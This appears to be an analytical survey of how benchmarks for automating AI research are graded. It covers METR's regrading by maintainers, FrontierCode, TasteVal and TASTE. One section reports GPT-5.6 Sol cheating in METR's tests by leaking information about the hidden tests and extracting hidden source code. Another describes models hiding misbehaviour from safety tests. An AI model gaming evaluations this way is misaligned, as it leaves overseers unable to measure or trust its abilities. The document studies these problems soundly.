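Benchmark designers rarely list the tasks they reject, so it is hard to tell how many their admission rules exclude. METR's paper gives one small example. METR staff wrote 71 of the single-step questions, some of which ask for a decision, such as which team at a company should investigate an alert. They then dropped every question that more than one of its three or four test-takers failed, which removed five, or 7 per cent. Some of the five may have been ambiguous and others just hard, and choices that take seconds are a poor guide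 to research anyway. The paper also describes how SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software engineering, filtered tasks for gradability. It began with tasks from large open-source projects and kept only those that were well-specified and that a program could check. To estimate how much real work such filtering removes, designers would need to start from a representative sample of researchers' tasks and record why they rejected each one they left out.

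### What the surveys count

An appendix to the paper by Kirgis and colleagues sorts 31 earlier tests and demonstrations of AI doing research by who or what evaluated them. Programs scored 22 of them, language models graded five and people reviewed four. Of the 22 scored by programs, 12 are benchmarks and ten are experiments in which AI systems improved a model, an algorithm or another agent. The four that people reviewed are all systems that carry out research, so the list contains no reusable benchmark that depends on human graders.

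The counts make these groups look more distinct than they are. RE-Bench is among the 22, although a language model judges one of its seven tasks. MLR-Bench, in which a language model marks research papers against a rubric, appears under LLM grading in the appendix but among the "automatically verifiable" tasks in a shorter list in the same paper. One entry, LifeSciBench, is about the life sciences, not AI. Kirgis and colleagues also compiled the list to argue for a different method, in which the researchers behind an unpublished paper grade an agent's attempt at the same question. None of this would overturn the majority of 22 out of 31, but that figure is a share of published projects, not the share of AI research that a program can grade.

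Automatic grading can accommodate original ideas, provided that a good one raises the score. Of the benchmarks described in the appendix, RExBench asks agents to implement 12 extensions to published AI papers, supplies the hypotheses and instructions, and checks whether the resulting code meets fixed criteria. ResearchGym is also scored by a program, but it requires agents to come up with the main idea. It gives them the data, comparison methods and test code from five recent papers and hides the methods the papers proposed. It is harder for an automatic grader to accommodate a project whose best result would be the discovery that the score was the wrong thing to improve.

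In *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) survey a wider field, from literature reviews and research ideas to peer review, much of it in sciences other than AI. They sort evaluations by the strongest claim each one can support. The weakest claim is that the output looks plausible. The stronger claims are, in ascending order, that the output is correct under defined checks, that the process was competent, that the results hold up when judged against human performance or for usefulness, and that the work contributes something to science. Most of the works they classify support only the claim of correctness. They place none at the top level, which they mark as a direction for future evaluations. They place RE-Bench one level below the top because human experts attempted the same tasks. That comparison makes its scores easier to interpret but doesn't widen the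 range of work they cover.

In several benchmarks, the designers have already done the planning. SciCode, a test of scientific programming, uses problems that experts have split into smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues note that it therefore measures whether a system can carry out a plan, not whether it could have devised one. MLRC-Bench, which uses seven machine-learning research competitions, does ask agents to propose their own methods. Ratings of how novel those methods were had almost no correlation (−0.06) with how well they worked. Both measures could still be accurate, since novel methods don't always work better than familiar ones, but readers can't judge novelty from the competition score alone.

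Designers have tried to extend automatic grading to the conclusions of research, with mixed results. DiscoveryBench scores an agent's final hypothesis by how closely its conditions, variables and relationships match a reference answer. An agent based on Llama 3, an older model, scored 12.1 when it wrote code to analyse the data. The model scored 11.5 without the data, presumably by working from the wording of the question and the variable descriptions. The scores are so low that the model may simply have been bad at data analysis, but comparing a conclusion with an answer key still can't show whether the evidence led to it. BLADE, a test of data analysis, comes closer to scoring judgment because it compares an agent's choices of variables and statistical models with several choices that experts consider defensible.

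### What researchers say they do

In 2024, before agents could do much AI research, Owen interviewed eight researchers about their work. Six stressed the importance of planning, though it takes up little of their time, and one explained that if you choose an uninteresting topic, the rest of the project will be uninteresting too. All eight said that engineering and debugging were important and took up a lot of time. The benchmarks therefore concentrate on the engineering and debugging that take up most of researchers' time, and mostly omit the planning decisions that determine whether a project is worthwhile.

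Owen showed his interviewees two tests that were then in development. In one, an agent had to replace part of a language model with a cheaper variant and measure the effect. In the other, it had to fix an error in code for graphics processors. One interviewee thought that an agent able to do the first kind of work would automate 60 per cent of their time. Another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". If we take the second answer to mean three days out of 60, Amdahl's law gives the two researchers very different limits on how much faster they could work:

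$$\frac{1}{1-0.60} = 2.5 \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{1-0.05} \approx 1.05$$

These off-the-cuff estimates from two people with different jobs are a reason to distrust any single figure for the share of AI R&D that a program can grade.

The sceptical interviewee also objected to the debugging test, saying that a bug that produces an error message is comparatively easy to find, and that an agent that could work out why code runs normally but gives wrong results would be "infinitely more useful". In the test, the agent knows from the start that there is an error to fix. Another interviewee asked what a researcher should conclude when an agent tries a new method and reports failure, since the method might be bad or the agent might have made a mistake. Both interviewees were describing the problem of deciding whether a result is real, which the tests mostly did not require the agent to do.

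Some work is missing from the benchmarks for reasons other than the need for automatic grading. Two interviewees emphasised the difficulty of organising training across many machines, and Owen records no concrete proposal for testing it. The details of how to do this seldom appear in research papers, and they matter most to teams with a lot of computing power. Another interviewee complained that none of the sample tests covered building and improving datasets. A program could grade that work by training a model on the new data and measuring its performance, and Owen lists such a test among the suggestions.

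*Measuring AI R&D Automation* finds that, as of early 2026, benchmarks still focus mainly on software engineering and neglect the generation and prioritisation of research ideas. The paper roughly follows Owen's breakdown of the work, so it isn't a fully independent account of what researchers do. It adds that as AI takes on more, people may spend more of their time verifying that experiments were designed and run properly. If so, judgment-heavy work would become a larger part of the human job as agents got better at everything else. The paper recommends that companies track how their researchers spend their time. Owen had made a similar suggestion, including the use of screen recordings. Such records could show how much of researchers' work the benchmarks leave out.

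### Whether safety research suffers more

Safety research also has problems with clear scores. In *Automated weak-to-strong researcher*, an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, several agents worked in parallel on a well-known one. People may eventually have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. To study this now, researchers use a weak model in place of the human supervisor and train a stronger model on its often mistaken answers. They hope the stronger model will learn the task those answers were meant to teach, without copying the errors.

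Progress on this problem is easy to express as a number. Researchers commonly use the share of the gap between the two models that the training recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model taught by the weak one} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model taught with correct answers} - \text{weak model}}$$

Suppose the weak model gets 60 per cent of test questions right, and the strong model would get 90 per cent after training on correct answers. If the strong model gets 75 per cent after training on the weak model's answers instead, it has recovered half the gap. An agent can try one training method after another to raise this number, much as it can with the speedrun. Kirgis and colleagues class Anthropic's experiment as scored by a program, based on how well the resulting models performed. They add that Anthropic reported an improvement over a limited human comparison.

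The calculation works only if somebody has the correct answers. The research is meant to prepare for a situation in which supervisors need the method because they don't have those answers. Someone must therefore judge whether a technique that recovers the gap on questions with known answers would also work on questions that no person can check. Even a high score can't settle this. The experiment is good evidence that agents can contribute to safety research once people have made a problem measurable, but much of the difficulty is in making it measurable without losing what made it important.

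*Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that it may be harder to use AI to speed up safety work than capabilities work, because safety is harder to measure. Its example is an AI system that hides its misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves 10 times in 1,000 trials and a test catches eight of them. After new safety training, the test catches four. The model might now misbehave only five times, with the test still catching 80 per cent of cases. Or it might still misbehave 10 times but avoid detection more often, so that the test catches only 40 per cent. The score improves by the same amount either way. Capabilities scores can also mislead, for instance when a model has seen the test questions, but a model that predicts text badly has no comparable way to hide this when its loss is measured on new text.

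The benchmarks offer little evidence about whether this difference matters in practice. None of the seven RE-Bench tasks is about safety, and Anthropic's experiment is the only one of the 31 entries in the appendix whose description concerns a recognisable safety problem. But METR builds tests of AI R&D because it worries about how fast capabilities could grow, which gave it a reason to choose capabilities tasks whether or not safety tasks were harder to grade. Plenty of capabilities research is also hard to measure, including the choice of what to work on. A proper comparison would take ordinary projects from each field and measure what share of the work a program could grade.

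*Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that companies track the automation of safety and capabilities research separately, and names evaluations and staff surveys as the easiest ways to start. Separate evaluations would again include only the safety tasks that can be measured. Surveys can cover all of a team's work, but people are not very good at judging how much AI helps them. Rein told Filan about an earlier METR trial in which AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by about 20 per cent on average, and the developers' estimates of the effect were badly off.

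## Comparisons of automatic scores with human review of the same work

Having a person review work that an automatic grader has already scored can show what the grader misses. The agent, task and solution stay the same, so any difference in the verdict comes from the grader. METR has run two such comparisons on code for open-source projects, where contributors propose changes (pull requests) and maintainers decide whether to merge them into the official version.

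### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to merge

For METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 jobs that human contributors had already finished. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a library of JavaScript functions, and three from Hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. The jobs had taken people between 20 minutes and four hours, and 1.3 hours on average. METR chose only jobs for which the contributor had also written tests, hid those tests from the agent, and then used them to grade its code.

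The code passed all of a job's tests in 38 per cent of runs. METR then reviewed one run from each of 15 jobs by hand, asking whether a maintainer could merge it without substantial extra work. Four of the 15 had passed their tests, but none was ready to merge. The reviewers looked for five kinds of problem:

| Problem | Share of the 11 submissions that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
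|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Errors of formatting, style checks or data types | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults, such as long-winded or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Every submission had at least three of these problems. The two columns look similar except in the first row, so passing the tests was a poor guide to the other qualities. But the last column covers only four submissions, so each one changes a percentage by 25 points and the figures are imprecise. If half of all test-passing submissions were ready to merge, a sample of four would still contain no mergeable ones about 6 per cent of the time.

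One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting emoji and other characters made of several parts. The agent's version passed thorough tests and worked as well as the human-written one. But it was longer, it didn't use an existing library function that would have done part of the work, and the agent hadn't written adequate tests or documentation for it. METR estimated that fixing these problems would take 15 minutes.

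The estimated repair time averaged 42 minutes across all 15 submissions and 26 minutes across the four that passed their tests. The 26-minute average is about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original jobs took on average. The reviewers made these estimates by comparing the agent's code with the human version, and METR calls them very rough. Even so, they suggest that "none ready to merge" understates how useful the code was, since an engineer might well be glad of a draft that needs 26 more minutes of work.

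### What maintainers accept

The reviewers in that first comparison worked for METR, not for the projects. In a larger follow-up, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 tasks without being told who had written them. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

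The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had actually merged years before, and accepted only about 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human one. If maintainers accept 34 per cent of a model's work, its adjusted score is

$$\frac{34\%}{68\%} = 50\%$$

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic grader. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed the tests. Some of the rejected code only broke the project's style conventions, but some broke other code or failed to solve the original problem.

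METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons:

| Model | Time horizon according to the automatic grader | Time horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 comes second in one column and ties for last in the other, which fits METR's finding that it wrote untidier code than the Anthropic models. The figures are unstable because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and several of these horizons are extrapolations. There is strong evidence that the automatic grader gives much longer horizons, but only weak evidence that the gap is growing. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automatic scores, though the difference was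 only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12, among models that led the field at release.

The human acceptance rate is uncertain too. With 47 changes, sampling error alone gives a 95 per cent interval from about 55 to 81 per cent, so the model in the example could have an adjusted score from 42 to 62 per cent. METR's published margins don't include this uncertainty. The gap also differed between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest changes, so we can't tell whether the project or that maintainer has stricter standards.

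METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. But the agents were also at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. METR therefore doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do, and expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems.

Automatic graders also reject good work. METR had maintainers review a few changes that had failed SWE-bench Verified's tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid solution for only one task. OpenAI has been more critical of the benchmark. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning it, flawed tests and leaks of its tasks into training data. OpenAI explains elsewhere that contributors write tests to check their own change, so the tests can fail a different solution that works just as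 well.

### Writing the maintainer's standards into the grader

If maintainers care about things the tests don't cover, benchmark designers can try to add criteria for them. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark to measure whether a maintainer would merge the code. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers turned their standards into criteria for tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The 150 tasks in the first version therefore took at least 6,000 hours of expert work.

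A program and an LLM judge grade the finished solutions, and no maintainer reads them. The program checks whether the code works, whether it breaks anything else and whether the agent changed files it had no reason to touch. It also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. The LLM judge marks softer qualities such as readability. Criteria are either blockers, which a maintainer would insist on, or lesser points. A solution that misses any blocker scores zero, and other solutions get a weighted total.

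One task is to write a new function that a program should use to print all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. A user would see no difference, but if somebody later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had made correct use of the function a blocking requirement, so the solution scored zero even though the program behaved correctly.

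To find weak criteria, each task's author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then writes an unusual but valid one to see if the grader rejects it. Lu and colleagues report a false positive rate 81 per cent below that of SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark. Cognition made this comparison itself and sells a product that such benchmarks rank.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43 per cent more blockers. It also gives more weight to thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the instructions mention only one place. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5 per cent, down from 54.6 on version 1.1. Lower-ranked models fell much further, with Kimi K3 going from 44.2 to 17.7 per cent. The reference solutions also change 89 per cent more lines of code than before, so it is unclear how much of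 the drop comes from the stricter criteria.

Cognition's own model scored only 23.9 per cent on version 2.0 of the benchmark. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) had advertised a score of 50.0 per cent for the model on version 1.1, within a point of a leading Anthropic model. With the new version, Cognition's model dropped from third to sixth among the eight models the company lists. This is some reassurance that Cognition did not bias the benchmark in its own favour. It also shows that a model can come close to the leaders under one version's merging standards and fall well behind under the next.

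FrontierCode weakens the claim that automatic grading must leave out quality. People can make many of their judgments beforehand and write them down, if somebody pays for their time. These written judgments are still a proxy for what a maintainer would decide. Real merge decisions are also an imperfect standard. In 80 per cent of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, and Cognition says its audits often found subtle flaws in the merged code.

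### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

The comparisons so far concern what automatic results leave out, but the results themselves can also be questionable. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the testers had to decide which passes to count, because the model had often got the right result by improper means. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

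METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, to get a better score. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same agent software. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
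|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate is about level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

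The way METR calculates a time horizon explains the size of the swing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* models the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model succeeds on 90 per cent of one-hour tasks and 60 per cent of eight-hour tasks. The curve through those two points crosses 50 per cent at about 12.8 hours. If the testers now decide that another fifth of the eight-hour attempts were legitimate, success there rises to 80 per cent, the curve becomes much flatter, and it doesn't cross 50 per cent until about 280 hours. (These success rates are invented.) No task in the example takes anything like 280 hours. The estimate comes from extending the curve far beyond the data, and METR likewise warns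 that 270 hours is well outside the range where its suite is reliable.

None of the three rules is clearly right. A stolen answer doesn't show whether the model can do the task, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability. Counting it as a success credits work that nobody would want. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

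METR decided that none of the figures was a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend in AI abilities to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI R&D. That conclusion may well be right, but it is an expert's interpretation of incomplete evidence. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication, although METR says it changed no conclusions at their request.

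### Tidy and messy tasks in the same suite

Researchers can also keep the grader the same and compare tasks within one suite to see whether agents do worse on those that look more like ordinary work. METR made an early attempt with its messiness ratings, which give each HCAST and RE-Bench task a point for every messy feature. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that each extra point lowered average success on HCAST tasks by roughly 8.1 per cent, after allowing for task length.

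The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. If the same straight line continued that far, success would be between 47 and 96 per cent lower on a research paper than on an average task. That range is too wide to be much use, and the suite contains no task messy enough to test whether the line stays straight. The same limit applies to METR's more hopeful finding about trends. On tasks of under an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half, but even the messier half was much tidier than research.

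In 2026 another researcher tested a wider set of explanations on METR's tasks, including the idea, favoured by Redwood Research, that agents do best when they can easily check their own work. The researcher had GPT-5.4 explore each task and rate it on about 25 features, then compared the success of four recent models with what the task's length predicted. The three features that had seemed most promising beforehand had small effects with wide margins of error, and one of those effects was the opposite of what was expected. Of the remaining features, only whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew had a statistically clear effect in the expected direction. This result was borderline and appeared on just one of three measures.

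The AI ratings may have been inaccurate, yes-or-no answers are crude, and the human times used to set each task's expected difficulty are imprecise. Any of these could hide a real effect. The researcher pointed out that every task in the suite is a software task that a program can grade, and still believes models are much better at some kinds of task than others.

Statisticians call this last problem range restriction. When a sample covers only part of the range of some feature, the feature will look less important than it is. Suppose that across all AI R&D work the correlation between messiness and failure is $r$, and that messiness varies $u$ times as much in the suite as in the work as a whole, measured by standard deviation. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation inside the suite is

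$$r_{\text{suite}} = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

With $r = 0.6$ and $u = 0.4$, the correlation within the suite falls to about 0.29. Messiness would then explain 36 per cent of the variation in failure across all the work but only 8 per cent within the suite, and a small study could easily miss that effect. These values are only an example, because nobody has measured $r$ or $u$ for AI R&D.

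More tasks would help measure the effect of a feature like messiness, which varies somewhat within the suite, but not the effect of gradability, because ten times as many tasks chosen the same way would still include none that a program can't score. The weak results of 2026 are therefore compatible with either a large difference between gradable and ungradable work or no difference.

### Why a code review doesn't measure research judgment

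METR's two regrading studies have the same blind spot, because both began with jobs that came with tests. They do show that a program can overstate success even on work it is able to grade. This adds to the error from leaving other work out. In the earlier example, a program could grade 40 per cent of the work, and the AI system succeeded at 90 per cent of that and 30 per cent of the rest, for a true rate of 54 per cent. If reviewers would reject half of the successes that the program counted, the true rate falls to

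$$0.4 \times 0.45 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.36$$

The 30 per cent for ungradable work is still a guess, because in every job that METR regraded, somebody had already found the problem, described it and decided it was worth solving. The reviewers judged whether the solution belonged in the project. By that standard, a maintainer reviewing the team's new optimizer could approve clean, well-documented code for a method that saves no computing time, or send back an untidy script that contains an excellent idea.

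The size of the gap may not carry over to AI R&D either. METR notes that large, mature projects such as stdlib-js have unusually high standards for documentation and formatting, and that agents may do better where those matter less. Researchers often write code for a single experiment and never use it again, so they can accept much of what a maintainer would reject, but not code that passes its tests and still does the wrong thing. Users of an open-source project will probably notice such a mistake and complain, whereas in an experiment it produces a plausible result that the team may spend the next month building on.

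## Tests that turn research judgment into a score

A maintainer can say whether code is fit to merge, but there is no equivalent standard for a choice of experiment, so designers who want to score research judgment must use a proxy. They have tried the results of the experiments a model chooses, the preferences of experienced researchers, the citations that published ideas later receive, and the gains from a discovery the model hasn't seen. The best models now beat experts when scored on experimental results, but models have so far done poorly on the other three measures.

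### Judging a researcher by its results

Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn of P-Zero Research built *TasteVal* to measure part of research taste, which they define as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Their test supplies the problem and scores experiment design and interpretation together.

To keep coding skill out of the score, Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two agents. The Researcher, the model under test, describes an experiment in words, reads the resulting report and decides what to try next. It may not write or run the experiment's code. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out each experiment as described and reports the numbers without interpreting them. Two other language models check the messages between them. One rejects descriptions so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions, and the other rejects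 reports that contain advice or reveal the score on the hidden test data.

The eight tasks are secret so that no model can train on them, but Jaffe and Sherburn have published one that they didn't use. The Researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. Its score is the model's loss on clean text, averaged equally over the languages. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. An equal split would give each language about 55.5 million tokens, so the model would read the Zulu text more than four times. The Researcher might accept that much repetition, give Zulu a smaller share, or first find out how much of the Zulu text is spam, and it has to decide which of these options is worth an experiment.

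Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, an Nvidia graphics processor, within 120 hours of elapsed time. Only the processor's working time counts toward the 40 hours, so a Researcher can stop to think between experiments without losing any. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read up on the field for four to 16 hours beforehand, and barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, using the same Coder under the same limits, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

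To compare a model with that baseline, Jaffe and Sherburn calculate

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{GPU hours the expert needs to reach a score}}{\text{GPU hours the model needs to reach the same score}}$$

at the final score of whichever attempt did worse. Suppose the expert finishes after 40 hours with a score that the model had already reached after 20. The multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If a weaker model needs all 40 hours to reach a score that the expert reached in 10, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. The average across tasks is a geometric mean, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another make 1.

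This ratio is uninformative when a model is far from the experts' level. A model that passes the experts' best score in its fifth hour gets a ratio of 8 no matter how much higher it later scores. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5 and the oldest with GPT-4, then use models between these reference points to convert the results to the experts' scale. The newest models' multipliers depend on this chain of comparisons.

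Among the 20 models that Jaffe and Sherburn tested, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with a multiplier of 2.30 (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). On average, it matched the experts with less than half the computing. Each of its attempts cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert's, nearly all of it pay. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but dropping that task for everyone hardly changes its multiplier. Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also scored above 1, at 1.72 and 1.60, though their intervals include 1, which is parity with the experts. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ between tasks by orders of magnitude.

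### Two trends from the same runs

According to *TasteVal*, the compute multiplier of leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95 per cent interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn also calculated a performance multiplier, which scores the quality of each final result regardless of the computing it took. A deliberately weak starting solution scores 0 and the experts' best scores 1. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (8.4 to 29.8), with no clear acceleration. Opus 5.5 scores 1.14 on this measure, a much smaller lead over the experts than its compute multiplier of 2.30.

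The two trends are compatible, because late in an attempt it takes a lot of extra computing to improve the score a little. Suppose that each doubling of computing adds $d$ to the score, for the expert and the model alike. A model that finishes at $P$, where the expert finishes at 1, then has a compute multiplier of

$$2^{(P-1)/d}$$

If $d$ is 0.1, a final score of 1.1 gives a multiplier of 2, a score of 1.2 gives 4 and a score of 1.3 gives 8. Small, steady improvements in the score appear as repeated doublings of the computing saved. The two figures for Opus 5.5 would fit a $d$ of about 0.12, although real attempts don't follow such a smooth curve.

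A company short of processors would care about the computing saved. If it wants results its own researchers couldn't reach, the slower trend is more relevant.

The choice matters for forecasts too. Jaffe and Sherburn put the recent growth of the compute multiplier into the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI could speed up its own development. Better taste alone then made each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last in 88 per cent of simulations, up from 51 per cent. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe this as a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes, among other things, that skill at choosing problems grows as fast as skill at choosing experiments, but *TasteVal* doesn't measure how models choose problems.

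### Research taste or skill at raising a number

The machine-learning researchers David Pfau and Dylan Hadfield-Menell object that *TasteVal* measures how well a model optimises a metric. The design supports their objection, since every task comes with a validation score computed on the same kind of data as the hidden test, and scoring typically takes less than ten minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn concede that researchers at the frontier rarely have such a clean signal and often have to build their own measure of progress.

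They also had a language model classify the originality of 540 of the submissions that models had picked as final. Most followed a known recipe or combined known parts. Some changed a part, but none contained a part new to the literature. Neither did any of the experts' submissions, of which 20 per cent followed a known recipe, 72 per cent combined known parts and 8 per cent changed one. Forty hours on one processor may be too little time to invent a new part, or these tasks may not reward doing so. Either way, a high multiplier is not evidence that a model can invent a new kind of method.

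To test how much depends on a visible score, Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions of four tasks. These withhold the validation data and tell the Researcher that a hidden score exists, but not how it works. Opus 5's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057, though with so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The models were also at a disadvantage in the comparison with experts, who had worked on the clear versions. Both models built their own test sets in almost every attempt. Opus 5 often looked for public data that resembled what it guessed the hidden data to be, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Deciding what to measure takes a lot of judgment, and a program could grade it here because the designers had kept a hidden test score.

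Pfau and Hadfield-Menell's objection therefore fairly describes the main tasks, but *TasteVal* does measure judgment inside a well-specified task. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, had the same visible metric and the same Coder as Opus 5.5, but its multiplier was 0.07, meaning that the experts needed under three hours to match what it achieved in 40. Older models such as o1 often just varied the settings of their first working solution. Opus 5.5 proposed only about 24 experiments per attempt, about half as many as the experts, so it must have been fairly good at choosing which ones to run.

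Even there, the final score can hide a weakness. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random start. It still scored 1.72, perhaps because mistaking luck for progress wastes only some of the 40 hours. Outside the benchmark, a team may carry the same mistake into its next project.

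### Experts' preferences as the answer key

Researchers choose between projects before running any experiments, so there is no result to score the choice against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses the preferences of AI safety researchers instead. The model reads two research proposals and picks the better one.

To produce the proposals, Baig and colleagues started with 93 projects that researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellowship programme, and had Claude Opus 4.6 infer what questions might have motivated them. They added some questions of their own and kept 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote and refined many proposals for each question, of which three per question survived, making 135 in total. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were, with four researchers scoring each question's proposals.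 They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

To turn the scores into an answer key, Baig and colleagues selected pairs of proposals that the same researcher had scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about after the discussion. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances, which reduced the total to 92.

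They estimated human performance by comparing these answers with the scores of the two other researchers who had rated the same question without discussing it with the first. Most pairs combine proposals from different questions, which often had different reviewers, so for each proposal they picked one of the two other researchers' scores at random. They then counted how often the proposal labelled better had the higher score. Leaving out ties, it did in 77 per cent of 85 pairs. Agreement was 83 per cent when another researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs.

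Claude Fable 5 scored highest, choosing the correct answer 60 per cent of the time. The other models scored as low as 41 per cent, and none of these did clearly better or worse than guessing. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so the ranking of models means little.

The gap between 60 and 77 per cent understates the difference if the researchers themselves make mistakes. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each researcher finds it independently with probability $q$. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

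$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.77$$

which gives a $q$ of about 0.87. A model that matches such a researcher's answers 60 per cent of the time would itself be right in about 64 per cent of pairs. On these assumptions the gap is 23 points, not 17. It would be smaller if the confident researchers who supplied the answers were more accurate than the colleagues who checked them.

Part of the gap may have little to do with taste. Baig and colleagues told both researchers and models not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy by 17 points when both proposals came from the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs. They report that Fable 5 reached 69 per cent accuracy on the 74 pairs from different questions. Longer reasoning also raised its overall accuracy, from 48 per cent at the lowest setting to 60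 per cent at the highest.

### What the filtering removes

Before filtering or discussion, the researchers agreed 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. Discussion alone didn't help, and agreement afterwards was 49 per cent. It rose to 68 per cent only among judgments that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. For proposals from the same question, requiring a two-point gap raised it further, to 83 per cent. Agreement isn't one of the filter's criteria, but the filter selects the kind of pair on which researchers agree more often.

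Some of the disagreements that a benchmark drops are noise. Baig and colleagues analysed the recorded discussions and attributed 17 per cent of disagreements to one researcher misreading a proposal and another 6 per cent to confusing text. Removing those improves an answer key. But 23 per cent arose because researchers had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21 per cent because they gave different weight to a project's importance, novelty and chance of success. A benchmark that drops these disagreements about research keeps the cases in which judgment is easiest to check, much as Wen and colleagues did when they removed ties from their pairs of competing ideas.

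The two-point rule is especially strict because the scores cluster in the middle. Of the 1,071 scores in the full dataset, 72 per cent were a 2 or a 3, and no pair made up of a 2 and a 3 can enter the benchmark. A team that has thrown out its weak ideas will usually be choosing between proposals of similar quality, and a model could do very well on the 92 pairs without being any help with that choice. Baig and colleagues could hardly have kept the close pairs as they were, since an answer key with 53 per cent agreement would have been nearly useless. But they could, for example, have used those pairs to test whether a model recognises that experts will disagree and can explain why.

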